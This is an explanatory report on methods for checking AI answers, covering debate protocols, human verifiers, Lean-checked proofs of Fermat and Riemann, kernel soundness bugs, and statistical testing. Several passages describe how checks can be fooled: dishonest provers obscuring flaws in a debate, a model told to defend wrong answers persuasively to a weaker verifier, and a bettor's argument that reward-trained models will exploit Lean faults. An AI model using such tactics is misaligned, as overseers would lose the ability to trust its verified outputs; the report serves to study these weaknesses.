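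This builds on *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. In one of the protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, prover A writes out every step of its work, prover B names a step it considers wrong, and the verifier examines only that step. If A's answer is wrong, at least one step must fail to follow from the steps it relies on, so B has an error to find. For a computation of T steps, an honest prover needs time roughly proportional to T log T, and the number of human judgements does not depend on T.

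The theorem guarantees that, against any opponent, an honest A wins when the claim is true and an honest B wins when it is false. Soundness therefore depends on B as well as on the verifier. If B overlooks the wrong step, the protocol accepts a wrong answer. This is most likely when A and B are copies of one model and miss the same errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose running the debate without human judges after training and trusting A's answer unless B objects, which makes the false-accept rate the rate at which B misses errors.

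People also disagree with each other, so another version of the protocol uses probabilities. In the paper's example, a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students, and A excludes a study as flawed. A must state how likely a human rater is to agree, say 3/4. If B objects, the verifier asks multiple raters, and A wins if the share who agree is close enough to 3/4.

Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore assumes that shifting every rater probability by at most ε changes the probability of the final answer by less than Kε, for some constant K. The number of human judgements grows with K². For a task of a million steps, the protocol saves work only if K is well below 1,000. With the constants printed in the protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The version of the theorem that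 Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked in Lean has different constants, and a tighter analysis might show that far fewer ratings are enough.

A single debate of this kind accepts a true claim at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40% of the time. Taking the majority result of about 130 debates would reduce both error rates to around 1%. Repetition works here because the 40% limit applies to every false claim.

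The theorem defines correctness by the raters' answers. If most raters share a misconception, an honest debate will confirm it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to an oracle that is wrong on some questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) develops single-prover protocols for computations that consult an oracle, so they don't depend on an honest opponent. According to Zhang and colleagues, the paper also defines correctness by human judgements.

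### Flaws that neither side can find

Writing out every step may be impractical for a long argument. In a *recursive* debate, A instead splits its claim into a few subclaims, B disputes one, and A splits that one further until the judge can decide. If A is dishonest, it can split an easy question into subclaims that are too hard for anyone to settle. Both debaters may know that the argument contains a flaw, but B can't say where it is. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it arose without prompting in experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020.

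*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes B's task. A, now the prover, still splits the claim into subclaims, but B, now the estimator, only assigns a probability to each one. The prover then picks a subclaim and states whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither side can locate the flaw, the prover can't reliably point to a mistaken probability, so the estimator wins.

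Suppose the prover splits a claim into 100 subclaims that must all be true, and one is false but nobody can tell which. B can give each subclaim a probability of 0.99. These probabilities are right on average and compatible with the whole claim being false, since by the Fréchet bound the probability that all 100 hold could be anywhere from 0 to 0.99. But B could give the same probabilities if all 100 subclaims were true and the prover could not show that each one was.

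The protocol therefore requires an honest prover to give a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. An argument that needs all 100 subclaims to hold is unstable. If the conclusion needed only 80 of them, lowering each probability from 1 to 0.99 would have little effect. The expected number of false subclaims would be one, so the probability that 21 or more were false would be at most 1/21, however the errors were correlated.

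An honest prover with a stable argument made up of solvable subproblems can always win. An honest estimator using a comparable amount of computation can win on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is unstable. However, the protocol rejects correct arguments that have no stable form. A long mathematical proof may well be one of these, because every step is essential.

These results describe an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator finds the best response to it. They guarantee correct answers to almost all questions drawn from a given distribution, but not to every individual question. They also don't show that ordinary training will reach the equilibrium. An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability with conditional probabilities, an error that three of the authors later found and fixed.

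### A person as the verifier

Interactive proofs usually assume that the verifier carries out its checks perfectly. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption for a person who questions a language model about a claim. For each check, someone must supply two numbers: a limit q on the probability that a false claim passes when the person performs the check correctly, and a lower limit h on the probability that they do perform it correctly. If every botched check counts as a pass, a false claim passes with probability at most

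1 − h(1 − q).

The person keeps an evidence score that starts at 1. Each passed check divides the score by the maximum probability that a false claim passes that check. A failed check sets the score to 0 and ends the review with a rejection. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, which keeps the probability of accepting a false claim to at most δ. For δ = 0.05, the threshold is 20. If the claim is false, the score never rises on average, and a non-negative score that starts at 1 and has this property reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20. This bound holds even if the model adapts its answers and the rounds are not independent.

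For a true claim to be accepted, the model must give an adequate answer in every round and the person must check it correctly, so each extra check adds another chance to fail. The probability of acceptance is at least the product of these success probabilities over all the rounds.

Zhang and colleagues apply this to the product of two 20-by-20 matrices and compare five rounds of Freivalds' check with multiplying the matrices directly.

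| Method | Limit on accepting a false claim | Lower limit on accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| Direct multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five rounds of Freivalds' check | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five rounds meet both targets of at most 5% and at least 90%. Perfect checking would give a false-accept limit of 2⁻⁵, or 3.1%, so human error adds little here. But the advantage over direct multiplication depends on an assumed value for how mentally demanding that multiplication is. If that value is halved, direct multiplication also meets both targets. The study had no human participants.

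A random check is less useful when it has little chance of finding an error. If the conference schedule has 100 requirements and an organizer performs each random check correctly 90% of the time, the schedule would have to pass 332 checks to reach the 5% target. The organizer would almost certainly perform at least one of them incorrectly. Checking each requirement once would be quicker and, if done without error, would show whether the schedule meets them all.

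The paper excludes creative work, personal preferences and contested judgements because they lack a usable truth condition. It also excludes claims whose evidence is unavailable and claims about how a program behaves on every possible input. Even for a suitable claim, the guarantee covers only one review of one fixed statement. It does not bound the overall error if a user keeps asking the model to revise its answer until a review succeeds.

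### Experiments with judges

Most experiments on debate measure how often a judge picks the right answer, so they do not test the theorems directly. Zhang and colleagues cite three studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the experimenters made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. A model consulted in practice may be wrong much less often, so the advantage could be smaller. In one study with human judges, the consultant caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

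The assumption that people judge small questions reliably has weaker support. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 in which William Saunders and colleagues showed each judge a single step of an argument. The judges identified some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. A debate that reduces a long argument to one disputed step still depends on a person's judgement of that step.

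Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one language model defended an answer and another questioned it. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set from which they used 513 multiple-choice questions. The table shows how often the verifier accepted the solver's first answer unchanged, and the ratio c/f, which determines how much acceptance raises the odds of a correct answer.

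| Questions | Solver and verifier | Correct answers accepted (c) | Wrong answers accepted (f) | c/f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 15% | 4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini | 54% | 4% | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57% | 3 of 8 | 1.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 32% | 0.8 |
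| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 37% | 2.0 |

On the harder questions, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as often as correct ones, so its approval gave no reason to trust an answer. None of these verifiers used checks with a known error bound, and their results show that dialogue alone can guarantee little.

In a further test on GPQA Diamond, the researchers gave Sonnet the correct answer and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 6% of these defences, or 9% when Sonnet was also told to keep its defence convincing and knew that the verifier was a smaller model. By comparison, Haiku accepted 15% of Sonnet's 47 honest mistakes. That sample is small, but a difference in this direction is plausible because honest mistakes occur mostly on questions that are hard for the solver, and probably for the verifier too, while the deliberate errors covered every question,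 including the easy ones. A developer who tests a verifier only on planted errors could therefore underestimate how often it accepts honest ones.

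## Machine-checked proofs

A *proof assistant* is software that checks every step of a proof, which a person or an agent writes as code. It applies fixed rules of logic, so how persuasive the argument sounds has no effect on the result. In Lean, the proof assistant behind Harmonic's claim and the largest results of 2026, a proof counts only if a small part of the program called the *kernel* accepts it, however the agents found it.

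This complete Lean theorem states that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement, and the rest is the proof. In the statement, m and n are natural numbers, `hm` is the hypothesis that m is twice some number a, and `hn` is the hypothesis that n is twice some number b. The conclusion is that m + n is twice some number c. The first two lines of the proof take a and b out of the hypotheses. The last line sets c to a + b and calls `omega`, a program that proves simple arithmetic facts, to show that m + n = 2(a + b).

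The kernel checks whatever `omega` produces, so a fault in `omega` can make `omega` fail but can't make the kernel accept a false step. If an agent wrote `a * b` instead of `a + b` in the last line, `omega` would find no proof and Lean would report an error.

As long as the kernel works as intended, it accepts only valid proofs, however rarely the agents produce one. If they find a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts, that proof is as reliable as one that passes on the first attempt. The agents' error rate therefore affects how many attempts they need, but not whether an accepted proof is valid.

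The same is true when agents split a proof into lemmas. Suppose the proof needs 30,000 lemmas, all of them true, and an agent proves each one with probability 1/2 per attempt. The agents have practically no chance of proving them all on the first attempt. But the kernel shows which attempts failed, so the agents can retry only those lemmas and need about 60,000 attempts in total.

### Large results of 2026

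In September 2026 Anthropic released a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Andrew Wiles had published the first proof in 1995, so the theorem was not in doubt. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, dozens of agents built on its Claude models worked for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. That is more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. The agents worked largely on their own, though a researcher occasionally told them what to do next.

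The agents made many mistakes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a companion document, describes several lemmas that were false in their first version. Agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it. On the final day, one reviewer approved a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only reasoned about. If nobody had noticed, the agents would have wasted time on a lemma with no proof, but the kernel would have stopped them from using it.

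The agents' shared platform checked each proof separately, treating the lemmas it used as true. Two false lemmas could pass this check if the proof of each relied on the other. So after the platform marked the whole theorem as proved, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems from source and checked that there were no circular dependencies.

Anthropic also used two external checkers. *Nanoda* is an independent version of the kernel, written in Rust. *Comparator* rechecks an untrusted proof and confirms that it proves a given statement, in this case the version of Fermat's Last Theorem already in Mathlib. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has led a project to formalize the theorem since 2024, compiled the code himself and ran the standard checks, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

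In October OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematics papers. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) counts 722 papers, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, but this is weak evidence that papers with Lean code are less likely to contain errors. Three papers chosen at random would all lack Lean code about 17% of the time, and these three aren't independent cases because they share one error. As of 12 November, nobody had systematically run the tests that the post recommends running before trusting AI-generated Lean code.

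In November the company Axiom Math announced that its agents had formalized the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry that mathematicians have been writing since 2005. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the agents turned about 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. They worked in parallel and chose many of their own tasks within a loose hierarchy. Mehta gives the company's account of the result and mentions no outside check.

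On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. If it is true, it gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the release as 175,187 files with about 17 million lines of code, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. Alpöge published no conventional paper. A prose version drafted with Claude was more than 250,000 pages long, and he says he has not mastered large parts of the argument.

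Volunteers began checking the code the same day. By that evening, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reported that every file compiled and that Lean's kernel had accepted them all. Nanoda and another independent checker had accepted the full proof. Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran these checks with the help of Claude Code, another Anthropic product, but dozens of other people also compiled the code and obtained the same proof file. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

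Their statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. Maier reports that on the morning of 22 November the kernel had not finished that check, and part of the official comparator run was also unfinished. By then no checker had rejected the proof, and the kernel had accepted every compiled file, so the unfinished runs repeated the check on a different copy.

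The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for solving the problem, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that the prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Alpöge's code also proves a generalized form of the hypothesis, but only for one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians often use "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" for broader claims.

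### Faults in the kernel

The *trusted base* of a proof is everything that must be correct for a successful check to establish the intended theorem. For a Lean proof, it includes the kernel, the axioms, the software around the kernel, and the match between the formal statement and the intended theorem.

A *soundness bug* is a fault that lets the kernel accept an invalid proof. One such bug can be enough to make the kernel accept a contradiction, from which every statement follows. Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026, an attacker could exploit it only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, and such an attacker already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect Comparator.

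The second was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Mathematicians believe this is true, though nobody has proved it. Kumar's code had no visible gaps, but it relied on a fault in how the kernel handled certain complex data types.

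In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes an account by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. According to that account, on 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later.

Proofs that exploited this fault also got past comparator. Nanoda did not have the fault, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel's fault and an unrelated one in nanoda. Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026 therefore urged anyone checking possibly malicious proofs to update both programs. The notes for a later Lean release list more soundness fixes, some for faults that also got past comparator unless the user ran an external checker too.

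Such faults bring back the problem of the base rate. If a statement is false and the axioms are consistent, no valid proof exists, so π is zero. Any proof that passes must then exploit a fault, and agents that keep trying have more chances to find one. How likely they are to succeed depends on how many faults remain and whether they look for them. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that people found very few soundness bugs for years, and that discoveries spiked briefly in 2026 because AI models had become good at finding them. He has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

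### Independent and verified checkers

One defence is to check the same proof with several programs. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection. A proof that exploits a fault in one checker will usually fail in another, although Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately written programs can share faults. Kumar's example shows that an attacker may not need a shared fault, because one proof can exploit a different fault in each checker.

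A stronger defence is to prove that a checker can't accept a contradiction. Lean now includes a checker with such a proof, con-leche, which de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Claude models wrote both the checker and the proof, under Breitner's close supervision. They proved that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that set theory contains objects for which all the accepted statements are true. A contradiction has no such model, so con-leche can't accept one, assuming the set theory used in the proof is consistent.

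Lean's official kernel checked this proof, so a fault in the kernel could in principle have let through a flawed proof about con-leche. But the flaw would have had to match a fault in the kernel, and con-leche's proof predates all of the agents' work on the Riemann Hypothesis.

The proof covers con-leche's checking algorithm but not the compiler or runtime it depends on. To reduce the risk from these unverified parts, Breitner used AI to translate the checker into Rust and proved that the new version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. De Moura argues that any remaining soundness bug in con-leche is probably in Lean's compiler or runtime, and that Rust's compiler and runtime are very unlikely to have the same bug. Both checkers accepted the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

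The extra checking takes little computing time compared with finding the proof. Con-leche checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads. Lean's new `lake check` command exports a proof and rechecks it in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer. With the `--paranoid` option, it also runs four additional kernels and a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects memory corruption.

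### Axioms and the surrounding program

Lean proofs normally rely on three standard axioms. The first makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, the second lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal, and the third is a form of the axiom of choice, which mathematicians widely accept. A Lean command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. If an agent adds its own assumption or leaves a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, the list should include it.

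An extra axiom can also bring more software into the trusted base. Lean lets an author do a calculation by running compiled code, which is much faster than doing it in the kernel. The kernel then accepts the result without checking it, and the axiom list records this as an additional assumption.

In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security company Trail of Bits reports finding a text-processing function whose compiled version returned a different result from its logical definition. The company used the resulting contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault, and anyone who printed the proof's axioms would have seen the extra one.

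Harmonic's solutions to the 2025 Olympiad problems also relied on compiled calculations, as Niels Voss notes in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion started by Rute (2025). Voss says Kim Morrison reviewed each use by hand and concluded that they were fine, though a little worrying because they triggered internal errors. Harmonic's "machine-checkable guarantee" therefore depended on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and some of the confidence in it came from Morrison's manual review.

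The program around the kernel creates other risks. Lean is also a general programming language, and a proof file can contain code that runs while Lean processes the file. This code can change how Lean reads the rest of the file or interfere with the checks. Voss lists several examples from the community's records. In 2023, Jannis Limperg used such code to build a proof of a contradiction that left no trace in the axiom list.

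False proofs can also occur without hostile code. The paper that introduced DeepSeek-Prover V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, included some. In an old version of Lean, a search command that failed could fill the gap with `sorry` without warning, and the false proofs relied on this. Printing the axioms would have revealed the problem.

Users can remove much of this risk by separating the finished proof from the code that produced it. Lean can export a proof as a plain data file, which can't run code, and a checker needs only that file. The volunteers who checked the Riemann Hypothesis proof used such an export. They also rebuilt the code in a sandbox with no network access and got an identical export, which makes it unlikely that hostile code had tampered with the first one.

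### Matching the formal statement to the theorem

A checker can confirm that a formal statement is true, but not that it is the statement the user had in mind. For example, Mathlib has two functions for counting primes. `Nat.primeCounting` counts the primes up to and including a number, while `Nat.primeCounting'` leaves out the number itself. Since 181 is prime, the first gives 42 for the student's question and the second gives 41. A checker would accept a valid proof that the second function equals 41, even though the student's question calls for the first.

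Comparator guards against an agent changing the statement. Someone the user trusts writes a *challenge file*, which contains the theorem without its proof. Comparator checks that the agents' proof establishes exactly that theorem, so the agents can't pass by weakening the theorem or redefining one of its terms. If the challenge file is wrong, comparator will accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

The Riemann Hypothesis is a favourable case because Mathlib already contained a formal statement that specialists had reviewed. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it. Maier also describes how volunteers combined the new proof with earlier work to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. This result passed a full comparator run. Anyone who doubts that Mathlib defines the zeta function correctly can instead read the inequality,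 which needs only much simpler definitions.

Most results don't have a reviewed statement to compare with. In the discussion that Rute started, Timothy Chow contrasts well-known conjectures with arbitrary lemmas in new papers. He argues that an average referee would find it very hard to establish that the Lean version of such a lemma matches the text, even with the author's cooperation. This problem applies to the 300 or so OpenAI papers with Lean code, each of which may contain several new theorems. It also applies to the Stacks Project, where definitions build on one another, so a single mistake could change the meaning of many later theorems. Many questions outside mathematics have no agreed formal statement.

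A wrong statement may be a more common problem than a faulty kernel. An anonymous commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reached this view after talking to people who know Lean better, and said that bugs in Lean seem to matter only when someone exploits them deliberately. This is one person's impression, not a measurement, but an agent or a person can easily write a wrong definition by accident, while getting a false proof past several kernels would usually take deliberate effort or a long search.

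### A bet on undetected false proofs

In September 2026 two specialists in formal methods (the use of mathematical proof to check software and other systems) publicly bet $256 on whether AI will produce a false Lean proof that experts fail to spot quickly. The "yes" side wins if someone publishes, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it, and nobody discovers its flaw for at least 48 hours. The flaw can be a subtle error in the statement or a fault in Lean.

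The bettor who expects this to happen argues that Lean's verdict is a convenient reward signal for training models, and that models trained on rewards tend to find ways to get the reward without doing the task. If a fault in Lean is easier to exploit than a theorem is to prove, training will favour the exploit. He also points to computer security, where attackers have found weaknesses that the designers' assumptions ruled out, including some in the physics of memory chips. And he thinks models are improving quickly enough to produce a false proof that would get past a cursory review by experts.

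The other bettor writes and reviews code that extends Lean, and he agrees that people will find more soundness bugs and that models will probably try to cheat. He is betting that experts will catch any resulting false proof in time. Lean gives them many ways to inspect a proof, and an exploit that gets past the kernel tends to show up under another kind of inspection. For example, if someone writes the faulty data type in the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the type reaches the kernel. Code that interferes with Lean also has to call a limited set of distinctive functions, which a text search can often find. If a false proof still passes, the experts can study its exported data file without running any of the original code.

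The second bettor considers long proofs a particular danger, because a small exploit is easy to find in a short file but not among millions of lines. Alpöge's release is too long for anyone to read, so the experts relied on programs to check it. The second bettor hoped that a verified kernel might prevent such exploits, and Lean included one by mid-October. A verified kernel makes kernel faults less likely to decide the bet, but it doesn't prevent misleading statements, which he says his analysis hardly covers. The terms also require someone to discover the flaw eventually, so if nobody ever caught a false proof, the wrong side would win.

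### Verified coordination code

Some developers describe a whole multi-agent system as formally verified. They may mean the software that coordinates the agents, in which case the proofs may not cover the agents' answers. Khan (2026) describes such a system in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* and states explicitly what the proofs cover.

The paper is about agents that read and write shared information at the same time. Suppose one agent reads that a trip is on 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight booking. Meanwhile, the user moves the trip to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books the flight for 14 June, although no part of the system has broken down. Khan calls this *stale generation*. In the paper's other three central errors, an agent relies on a tool that has since changed or disappeared, acts on work that another agent has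 withdrawn, or carries out actions in the wrong order.

Khan defines each error exactly and uses Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs, to verify 274 claims about the software. Some of the proofs show that the detectors report an error if and only if the recorded history of a run contains one by these definitions. Others show that particular versions of the coordinating software prevent particular errors. Khan notes that one of these versions prevents stale generation only under an extra condition.

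These proofs have a trusted base too. It includes the assumption that the operating software's locks work as specified and stop two agents from changing the same information at once. The proofs also model each agent's output as fully determined by its input, although a language model's output normally varies from run to run. The definition of stale generation does not count an outdated reading as an error if the agent would have written the same thing after reading the updated information, a possibility Khan acknowledges.

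In experiments with three families of models, a supervising agent withdrew a plan in 120 sessions, and the verified software prevented other agents from acting on it every time. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.5%, the upper limit that Khan reports. One method of protecting against stale generation added about 8% to the amount of text processed on one workload, while locking the information during each operation multiplied it by 1.6 to 2.3.

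None of the 274 claims concerns whether an agent's output is right. If the booking agent reads the new date correctly but books a flight to the wrong city, the shared information is consistent, the actions are in order and every theorem in the paper still holds.

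## Testing a claimed guarantee on data

When no proof covers a system's answers, an outside tester can run the system on tasks with known answers and count its mistakes. The conclusions the count can support depend on how many tasks the tester uses, how closely they resemble the tasks users will bring, and how reliably someone can mark the answers.

### How many trials a claim needs

By the rule of three, supporting a success rate of 95% at 95% confidence takes about 60 randomly drawn tasks without an error. The exact number is 59, because 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%. To support an error rate of at most p, the tester needs

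n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

errorless trials, rounded up. A tester who wants to allow for one error has to plan a larger test from the start.

| Claimed success rate | Trials needed, no errors | Trials needed, one error allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 3.4 errors per million | about 881,000 | about 1.4 million |

Short tests also fail many good systems. A system that is right 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 tasks without an error.

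MAKER's errorless run of 1,048,575 steps is one success at one whole task. A system that succeeds one time in twenty would produce such a run 5% of the time, so the run supports a lower bound of only 5% on whole-task success. If every step is an independent trial with the same error rate, the run supports an upper limit of 2.9 errors per million steps. A system at that limit would still complete the full puzzle only 5% of the time, because both bounds come from the same formula, (1 − p)ⁿ. The assumption helps only with shorter tasks, such as one of 10,000 similar steps, where it raises the bound to 97%. Without such assumptions, supporting a 95% success rate on the full puzzle would take 59 errorless runs, or about 62 million steps.

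Software engineers have met this limit too. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses the example of a flight-control program that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this requirement would fail about once every ten billion hours. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

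Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with the observer's prior beliefs. If an observer starts from a particular form of complete ignorance and sees a program run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

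Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. For MAKER's run, with time measured in steps, this means even odds that a second run of the same length would also be errorless. The 5% bound is lower because it is the smallest success rate the run can't rule out, whereas one half is a prediction.

A stronger prior belief would give a higher probability, but the observer has to justify it. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a median of a million hours before failure must essentially have believed that figure already. Some industries base such beliefs on detailed analyses. Strigini (2025) says in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that the analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents "are so often wrong", and adds that human wickedness is not the issue.

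### Calling the system twice

Developers who use voting avoid these sample sizes by assuming that errors are independent. A tester can check this assumption by drawing 1,000 tasks at random, running the system twice on each in fresh sessions, and counting the tasks it gets wrong both times. If the system errs on 5% of runs and the errors are independent, the expected count is 1,000 × 0.05², or 2.5. In the earlier example with 4% hard tasks, the average error rate is also 5%, but two agents both err on 2.6% of tasks, so the expected count is 26.

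Independent errors would produce six or more joint errors only about 4% of the time, so the tester can reasonably reject independence at six. The system with hard tasks would almost always produce at least that many. The tester calculates the expected number from the observed errors. If the first calls produce 60 errors and the second calls 45, the expected number of joint errors under independence is 60 × 45 / 1,000, or 2.7. For a group of different agents, the tester makes the same comparison for each pair. The tester should also check the answer key for the tasks with joint errors.

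Passing this test is much weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose the tester finds two joint errors, close to the number that independence predicts. At 95% confidence, the true joint error rate could still be as high as 0.63% of tasks, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08. The Six Sigma Agent's figure of 3.4 errors per million holds only if the correlation is at most about 0.00005. Detecting a correlation that small would take over a billion tasks, whereas testing the voted answers directly would take 881,000.

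Butler and Finelli made the same argument about programs that vote. Suppose each of three programs fails once in 10,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed that the programs fail independently would calculate a joint failure rate of 3 in 100 million per hour, over 300 times too low. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can refute a model of joint errors but can never confirm one for extremely reliable software.

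### Choosing which answers to return

Tasks with known answers can also help to decide which of a system's answers to trust. *Conformal prediction* returns a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. It works as follows:

1. Collect n calibration tasks with known answers that played no part in building the system.
2. Choose a score for how poorly an answer fits a task, such as the share of agents that did not vote for it.
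3. Calculate the score of the correct answer on each calibration task and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Use the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where α is the acceptable error rate.
5. For a new task, return every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration tasks and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. The guarantee relies on *exchangeability*, the assumption that swapping the new task with any calibration task would not change their joint probabilities. The score of the new task's correct answer is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores. It has a 95% chance of being among the 95 lowest, in which case the returned set contains the correct answer.

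For the student's question about primes, the set might contain both 42 and 43, and the method would give no way to choose between them. The 95% is also an average over tasks, so if 4% of tasks are hard, the sets could miss the correct answer on every one of them and still meet the target. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) introduces *conformal social choice*, a version for debates between agents, and states that it has the same limit: it does not guarantee safety for individual cases or subgroups.

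Most users want one answer or none. *Risk control* sets a threshold for returning an answer, so that errors among the returned answers stay below a target. In the version tested by Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, each answer has a score between 0 and 1 for how reliable it appears. A program starts with the strictest threshold that at least 20 calibration answers pass. It calculates the error rate among those answers and adds a margin for sampling error,

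√(ln(2/δ) / (2m)),

where m is the number of answers that pass and δ is the acceptable probability that the certificate is wrong. If the total is at or below the target α, the program tries the next lower threshold. It stops at the first failure and keeps the lowest threshold that passed. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration tasks, the true error rate among returned answers is then at most α.

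The margin is large for small samples. With δ = 0.1 and 500 passing answers, it is 5.5 percentage points, so a 10% target requires an observed error rate of 4.5% or less. With 150 passing answers, the same target allows no errors. Other methods can give tighter margins. Across 716 combinations of model, data set, score and target, this margin certified 51 at strict targets, while a method based on betting against the claim certified 80.

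No margin can overcome a high error rate without declining some tasks. Suppose a system is wrong on a share μ of all tasks and returns answers to a share q of them with an error rate of at most α. Even if every withheld answer is wrong, μ can be at most αq + (1 − q), so the system must decline at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the tasks. For one set of factual questions, Kotte's open-weight models were wrong 80% of the time on average. Any method that guarantees an error rate of 10% would have to decline at least 78% of those questions.

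### A debate that acts or defers

*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies calibration to a multi-agent debate. Three agents, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B, discuss a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, software averages the probabilities the agents give each option and takes the most likely option as the current answer. It summarises the debate with two numbers, the average probability of that answer and its lead over the second most likely option.

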